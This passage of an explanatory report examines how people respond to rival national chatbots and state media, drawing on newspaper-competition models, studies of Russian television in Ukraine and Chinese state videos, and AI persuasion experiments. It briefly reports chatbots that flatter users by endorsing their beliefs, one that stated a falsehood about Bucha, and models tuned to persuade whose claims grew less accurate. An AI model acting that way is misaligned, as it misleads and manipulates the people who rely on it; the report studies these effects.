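Downloadable models are harder to notice. DeepSeek released its model under the MIT licence, which lets other companies adapt it and build it into their products. A shop's help desk or a tutoring app can run on DeepSeek under a local name, just as some national models are built on foreign ones. The Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (2026) quotes a person who described a choice between Meta's Llama and Chinese models, alongside local ones such as South Africa's InkubaLM. The developer makes that choice, and the people who use the product may never hear of it.

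Users who don't know that an answer comes from a Chinese model can't take that into account when deciding whether to trust it or check it elsewhere. They may compare two products that run on the same model and treat the agreement as confirmation. Download figures don't show how many people use a Chinese model without knowing it, because one download can serve a single hobbyist or a million customers.

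### How many answers do people compare?

A hypothetical example shows how quickly the numbers shrink. Suppose that 20% of chatbot users also have a model from a second country, and that they check 5% of their political questions on it. If everyone asks the same number of political questions, then

share of political answers compared = 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

So people would compare 1% of the answers and take the other 99% without asking another country's model.

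The result depends on who compares answers. If the 20% asked three times as many political questions as everyone else, they would ask about 43% of all political questions, and the share of answers compared would rise to 2.1%. This is plausible, since people who follow the news closely are more likely to use chatbots for it.

The share of people who ever compare answers can also be much larger than the share of answers compared. Suppose each person asks 20 political questions a year, with the same 5% chance of checking each answer. Someone with two models then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of comparing at least once that year, and about 13% of all users would do so. The Beijing experiment suggests that even a few comparisons could matter if they convince people that the foreign source is worth consulting again.

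To replace the 20% figure, researchers would need a survey that asks each person which American, Chinese, European and local chatbots they use. Pew's figure of 2.4 products per user covers only American brands, and Microsoft's market shares don't show who uses two chatbots. Even a good survey would miss people who use a foreign model inside a product with another name.

The 5% is harder to replace, because the share of news users who ask about a source's reliability and the share who click through to the original measure other kinds of checking. Records of the questions volunteers ask each of their chatbots would be better, similar to Chen and Yang's records of the websites students visited. They would also show how many political questions each person asks, the third figure the calculation needs.

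## What rival state messages do to people's opinions

Some people see two countries' accounts of the same event, whether from chatbots, newspapers or television. They might combine the facts in both, believe whichever account suits them, or settle on a view between the two. Economists have worked out when competing newspapers should help readers, and political scientists have tested how foreign television and videos affect opinions. Research on slanted chatbots is newer and has mostly tested one chatbot at a time.

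### Newspapers that please their readers

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) argue in *The Market for News* that competition between newspapers can leave the typical reader worse informed but help anyone who reads them all. Their model assumes that people like news that confirms their beliefs, and that newspapers can slant stories to suit those beliefs. In the model, newspapers want only profit, all start with the same facts, and slant stories by leaving facts out, never by inventing them.

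Suppose the facts add up to a value d, such as the state of the economy, and a newspaper reports n = d + s, where s is the slant. For a reader who believes the value is b,

satisfaction = u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − price

Here u is the basic value of getting the news, χ is how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ is how much the reader dislikes contradiction. If all readers believe b, a newspaper pleases them most with a weighted average of their belief and the facts:

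n = (φb + χd) / (φ + χ)

A second newspaper with the same readers slants its news the same way, so competition lowers the price but not the slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest that readers' views of a foreign country, such as Russia or China, may be uniform enough for this to happen. If so, more domestic chatbots wouldn't correct a prejudice that most of a country's users share.

The result changes when readers disagree. Suppose the facts are neutral (d = 0), readers' beliefs range evenly from −1 to +1, and χ and φ both equal 1. A single newspaper aims at the middle and accurately reports 0. Two newspapers move apart, because similar newspapers have to compete on price. They slant towards −1.5 and +1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's belief, and report −0.75 and +0.75. Each reader buys the paper on their own side and gets a less accurate account than the single newspaper would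 give.

If one newspaper leaves out only bad news and another leaves out only good news, someone who reads both gets all the facts. This works only if the papers slant in opposite directions. If both leave out bad news, the less slanted one already contains everything in the other. Chinese speakers who check ChatGPT against Claude may have this problem, since Waight and colleagues found that both models favour Beijing more in Chinese than in English.

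Mullainathan and Shleifer therefore advise caution about bringing more Western news to the Arab world. It would mostly attract viewers who already sympathise with it, and networks such as Al Jazeera might respond by becoming more extreme.

Chatbots break some of the model's assumptions. A government can require a slant that users don't want. Some chatbots also state falsehoods, as Alice did about Bucha. A second chatbot can supply facts the first left out, but if the first stated a falsehood, the user has to decide which one to believe.

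Unlike a printed newspaper, a chatbot can also tailor its slant to each user. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that offer several perspectives, cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' beliefs almost 50% more than other people do. If an American and a Chinese chatbot both tell users what they want to hear, the two will slant the same way, and users will learn little by comparing them.

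### When competition makes suppression harder

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, are more optimistic about cases where a government, rather than the audience, wants the slant. They simplify a model by the economists Besley and Prat in which N newspapers all have a story that would embarrass the government. The newspapers that print it share revenue R, and the government can bribe each one to keep quiet.

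If all the others keep quiet, a newspaper that prints the story gets the whole of R, so each bribe must be at least R. Keeping the secret is worth V to the government, which won't pay more than that in total. It can therefore suppress the story only if

N × R ≤ V

If V is 10 and R is 3, the government can afford to silence three newspapers but not four.

This result holds only if every newspaper has the story and wants the revenue, everyone hears the news once one newspaper prints it, and the government pays newspapers rather than threatens them. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out in a footnote that threats can work differently. A government never has to carry out a threat that is frightening enough, so it can threaten any number of newspapers.

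China's Measures rely on threats of fines and closure, so having many Chinese chatbots doesn't necessarily make suppression harder. A foreign developer is harder to punish. Gentzkow and Shapiro also describe a simpler mechanism, in which newspapers differ in how much they would lose by defying the government, so having more newspapers makes it more likely that at least one will defy it. In 1971, a court stopped the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Three television networks then turned the documents down, but the *Washington Post* printed them.

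The assumption that everyone hears the news is the hardest to apply to chatbots. Newspapers repeat each other's scoops, but a chatbot's answer normally reaches only the person who asked. Most of the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's study didn't look for foreign news even when they had free access to it.

Competition can help even people who read only one source. In the nineteenth-century Crédit Mobilier scandal, most of the members of the US Congress who took bribes were Republicans. Republican newspapers at first called the story a lie, but they eventually reported as many of the key facts as Democratic newspapers did. Gentzkow and Shapiro think the editors expected some readers to learn the truth elsewhere. A Chinese developer with customers abroad may have a similar reason to be frank with them, but the law limits how frank it can be at home.

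### Russian television in Ukraine

A natural experiment on the Ukrainian border shows how people with different beliefs respond to the same foreign source. Russian analogue television reached some Ukrainian settlements near the border but not their neighbours, because the terrain affected the signal. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) used this difference to study Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, held soon after Russia annexed Crimea. They combined precinct election results with a survey of people's viewing habits, political attitudes and votes.

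The effect depended on what voters already thought. Russian television persuaded those who had previously supported pro-Russian candidates. It either had no effect on voters with negative views of Russia or turned them further against the Russian position. Because the region had traditionally supported pro-Russian candidates, the broadcasts increased the overall vote for politicians who opposed Ukraine's new government. The survey indicated that the broadcasts had changed attitudes and not just persuaded more supporters to vote.

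An average can hide such opposite effects. Suppose 60% of a town's voters lean towards Russia, and television raises support for a pro-Russian party by 10 points among them but lowers it by 5 points among the rest. Average support then rises by only 4 points, but the gap between the two groups widens by 15.

The study supports Mullainathan and Shleifer's assumption that people are more receptive to news that fits their beliefs. It also shows that a rival source can divide people even if it doesn't change what other sources report. But Peisakhin and Rozenas measured votes and attitudes, not knowledge, so their results don't show whether viewers became better or worse informed. The results also don't show how many people compared Russian and Ukrainian coverage.

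Hromadske's *This Is What Russian Propaganda Really Does To People* (2015) reports Peisakhin's view that partisan replies to Russian television might push pro-Russian viewers further away, and that factual journalism might work better. This is plausible, but the border study didn't compare the two.

### Chinese and American videos in 19 countries

To test what happens when people see both sides, Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, controlled what people watched, using real videos from the Chinese and American governments' foreign media. They ran the experiment in 2022 in 19 countries, including Kenya, India, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Britain.

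The Diplomat's *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (2024), by a member of the research team, describes how 6,276 people each watched two videos. The Chinese videos had clear source labels and were factually accurate but slanted. They praised China's government for responding to citizens' needs, reducing poverty and building infrastructure. The American videos promoted civil liberties, diversity and entrepreneurship.

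| Videos watched | Preferred China's political model to the American one | Preferred China's economic model to the American one |
|---|---|---|
| two about nature | 16% | 30% |
| two Chinese | 54% | 58% |
| one Chinese, one American | 32% | 40% |

Watching two American videos raised preference for the American political model by 8 percentage points compared with the nature group, according to *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023). The Chinese videos raised preference for China's model by 38 points. Most people already preferred the American model, so the American videos had less room to change minds. The Diplomat also credits the Chinese videos with higher production values and a more convincing subject, China's economic and political performance.

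The Chinese effect was less than half as large in the mixed group, but the American video may explain only a small part of that drop, because people in this group also watched one Chinese video instead of two. If one video has half the effect of two, a Chinese video adds 19 points to the preference for China's political model and an American one takes away about 4. That would give 31% in the mixed group, close to the 32% that the researchers found.

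This calculation is rough because a second video may add less than the first, and it assumes that every gain for the American model was a loss for the Chinese one. Still, the result is consistent with people simply averaging the two messages, and it doesn't suggest that seeing both made them more critical of either. A group that watched one Chinese video and one nature video would have made the effect of the American video much clearer.

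The question of which country's model someone should prefer has no correct answer. A person who learns that China has greatly reduced poverty may reasonably think better of its economic policy. Beliefs about facts are a better test of whether rival messages inform people. Many viewers knew little about China. Mazzocco reports that 43% of the nature group thought China had a democratic political system and 25% thought all adults there voted for the national leader.

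The Chinese videos improved people's ratings of China's democratic values as well as its performance. People who also saw an American video still rated China's performance more highly, but rated it lower on democracy. This is some evidence that a second account can correct a false impression, even when the first account contained no false statements. The American video helped because it covered something the Chinese one left out. It might not have helped if the two had made opposite claims about the same event.

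### Persuasion by chatbots

Unlike videos, chatbots can answer a person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Post-training models for persuasion made them as much as 51% more persuasive, and instructions in the prompt made them as much as 27% more persuasive. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual had smaller effects.

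The more persuasive models worked mainly by giving people a lot of information. The team checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A reader who believes whichever of two chatbots gives more information could therefore believe the less accurate one.

This weakens the hope that people will find the truth if they hear both sides. Gentzkow and Shapiro compare competing newspapers to opposing lawyers in a courtroom, but a trial works badly when one lawyer is much better than the other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have stronger arguments. The more capable of two national models might likewise persuade people even when the other is right.

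In many of these experiments, the models are told to change people's minds. Ordinary chatbots usually aren't, but they can still influence people through the values they emphasise. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that this kind of emphasis changed people's opinions on a policy issue. Moderates, for example, were more likely to lower their spending figures when the chatbot stressed shifting money to domestic priorities.

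Noticing the slant did not protect participants from it, though knowing more about AI helped modestly. The same paper cites earlier work by Fisher and colleagues, in which partisan models moved people's opinions towards the models' bias, even when those people had started with opposite views. Recognising the bias made little difference in that work either.

That differs from what happened near the Ukrainian border, where people who disliked Russia were either unpersuaded by its television or turned further against Russia. Perhaps viewers there, in the middle of a conflict, had a settled opinion of Russian television, while few people feel as strongly about a chatbot they used in an experiment. If so, chatbots that people come to associate with a particular government or party could become less persuasive to its opponents.

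### A Chinese label on an American model

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested whether Americans would resist a chatbot they believed was Chinese. In April 2026, 403 American adults each debated a chatbot presented as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the person's opinion on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid.

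On a 100-point scale, participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's side, from an average of 25.4 to 35.8. The chatbot's country label made no detectable difference to how far they moved, how often they conceded a point or how much they argued back. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't recall the chatbot's name and country, so the remaining participants had noticed the label. Before the debate, people trusted the "Chinese" chatbot's intentions somewhat less, but not its competence.

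The study was large enough to rule out a medium-sized effect of the label but not a small one, and the evidence was weaker for surveillance than for social media. The study also had no group without a debate, so some of the 10-point shift may have happened without one. The biggest limitation is the choice of topics. A Chinese company has no obvious interest in whether Americans think social media makes people stupid. People might be more suspicious if a Chinese chatbot defended China's claim to Taiwan.

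### Warnings that give a reason for doubt

Warnings about how a chatbot might mislead people have had clearer effects than the label.

| What people learned before the conversation | Participants in the study | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| the chatbot is Chinese, not American | 403 | none detected |
| ChatGPT is biased against your party | 2,144 | 28% less |
| chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may select information | 3,208 | 48% less |

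The 48% comes from Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments, Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about housing or to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions. The models tried to change their minds, and some participants first read a short warning. Without the warning, opinions moved about 8 points out of 100 towards the model's side. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this had no significant extra effect.

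The percentages in the table aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different topics and scales. But they suggest that a warning might work where a label fails, perhaps because someone told only that a chatbot is Chinese still has to work out what that means for its answers, while someone who reads Orchinik and Rand's warning learns that it may present only one side. In the 19-country experiment, the Chinese videos were also persuasive despite source labels.

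But being harder to persuade isn't the same as having better judgement. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) chose participants who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party and saw a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians.

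Without a warning, 34% of participants abandoned their belief after the conversation, compared with 22% of those who read the warning. Warned participants stayed interested, but they wrote more and argued more to defend a belief that was probably wrong. They also became less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, which is a problem if the aim is to get people to consult rival sources.

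Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of general trust in AI, so a warning that doesn't mention party politics may do less damage. But they only tested questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their results don't show whether the warning would also make people reject a well-supported correction. A government could use similar warnings to discredit accurate foreign chatbots. For example, Russian users told that ChatGPT is an American propaganda tool might also stop believing what it says about Bucha.

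### Having some way to check

Readers who see two contradictory accounts need a way to find out which is right. Without one, giving weight to both can make their beliefs less accurate. Someone who hears from ChatGPT that Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, and from Alice that Ukraine staged the killings, might conclude that the truth is uncertain, and would then have a less accurate belief than someone who used only ChatGPT.

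*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) explains why independent evidence also affects what sources report. People who can't check a report tend to judge its source by whether the report agrees with what they already believe, so a newspaper that wants to seem reliable has a reason to tell them what they expect. Bias should be less severe when people later receive independent evidence of what happened, because a newspaper that misled them then loses its reputation.

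This incentive works for an election forecast, which everyone can soon compare with the result. It works less well for a claim about who started a war, where the evidence may be scattered or secret. It also requires a developer that cares about its reputation for accuracy more than it fears its government.

Seeing both accounts helps most when each is accurate but incomplete. Knowing the source helps readers guess what may be missing, though a country label alone doesn't seem to be enough. Readers need a way to check a claim to tell whether it is true, so checking matters most when the accounts contradict each other. A link to an investigation or an official statistic can let them do this, but another chatbot trained on the same web pages may not. The argument for checking rests more on theory than on chatbot experiments. None of the studies by Liu and colleagues, DiGiuseppe and Robison,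 or Orchinik and Rand tested what happens when participants can consult independent evidence.

### The missing experiment with two chatbots

No published experiment appears to have shown the same people answers from both an American and a Chinese model and then measured their beliefs. Liu and colleagues' study comes closest, but each person talked to only one chatbot, and the "Chinese" chatbot was an American model.

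Researchers could draw questions from *Echoes of Power* (2025), which had ChatGPT and DeepSeek predict how far American and Chinese views would differ on a list of questions. ChatGPT predicted strong or extreme differences on 30 of them and DeepSeek on 25. Researchers would need to choose ones with well-documented answers, including some that the Chinese model answers better. Otherwise, participants could do well just by distrusting China.

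Six groups of about 200 people, roughly the number Liu and colleagues had for each label, could test the three conditions separately:

1. an American answer and an unrelated text
2. a Chinese answer and an unrelated text
3. an American and a Chinese answer, without labels
4. both answers, with the country of each and an explanation of what it might leave out
5. the same as group 4, plus original documents for checking the claims
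6. two unrelated texts

Comparing group 3 with groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of adding a rival answer, without the change in dose that complicates the 19-country results. Groups 4 and 5 would show the separate effects of knowing the source and being able to check.

The researchers should measure accuracy as well as opinions. They could ask how likely each participant thinks a set of claims is to be true, and score the responses with

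error = (p − t)²

where p is the probability the participant gives, and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose there is one true claim and one false one. A reader who gives them 80% and 20% has an average error of 0.04. One who believes both and gives each 90% has an average error of 0.41. Someone who has stopped trusting everything and gives both 50% scores 0.25. A warning that turned believers into cynics would therefore reduce the error, but not nearly as much as one that helped them tell the two claims apart.

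The study should record people's views of both countries beforehand, because the Ukrainian results show that opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. It should also question participants again a month later, since an opinion that changes during a ten-minute conversation may soon change back. Another group could choose which chatbot to ask and whether to ask the other one as well. If most of them asked only the chatbot that agreed with them, the benefits measured in the other groups would rarely occur outside the laboratory.
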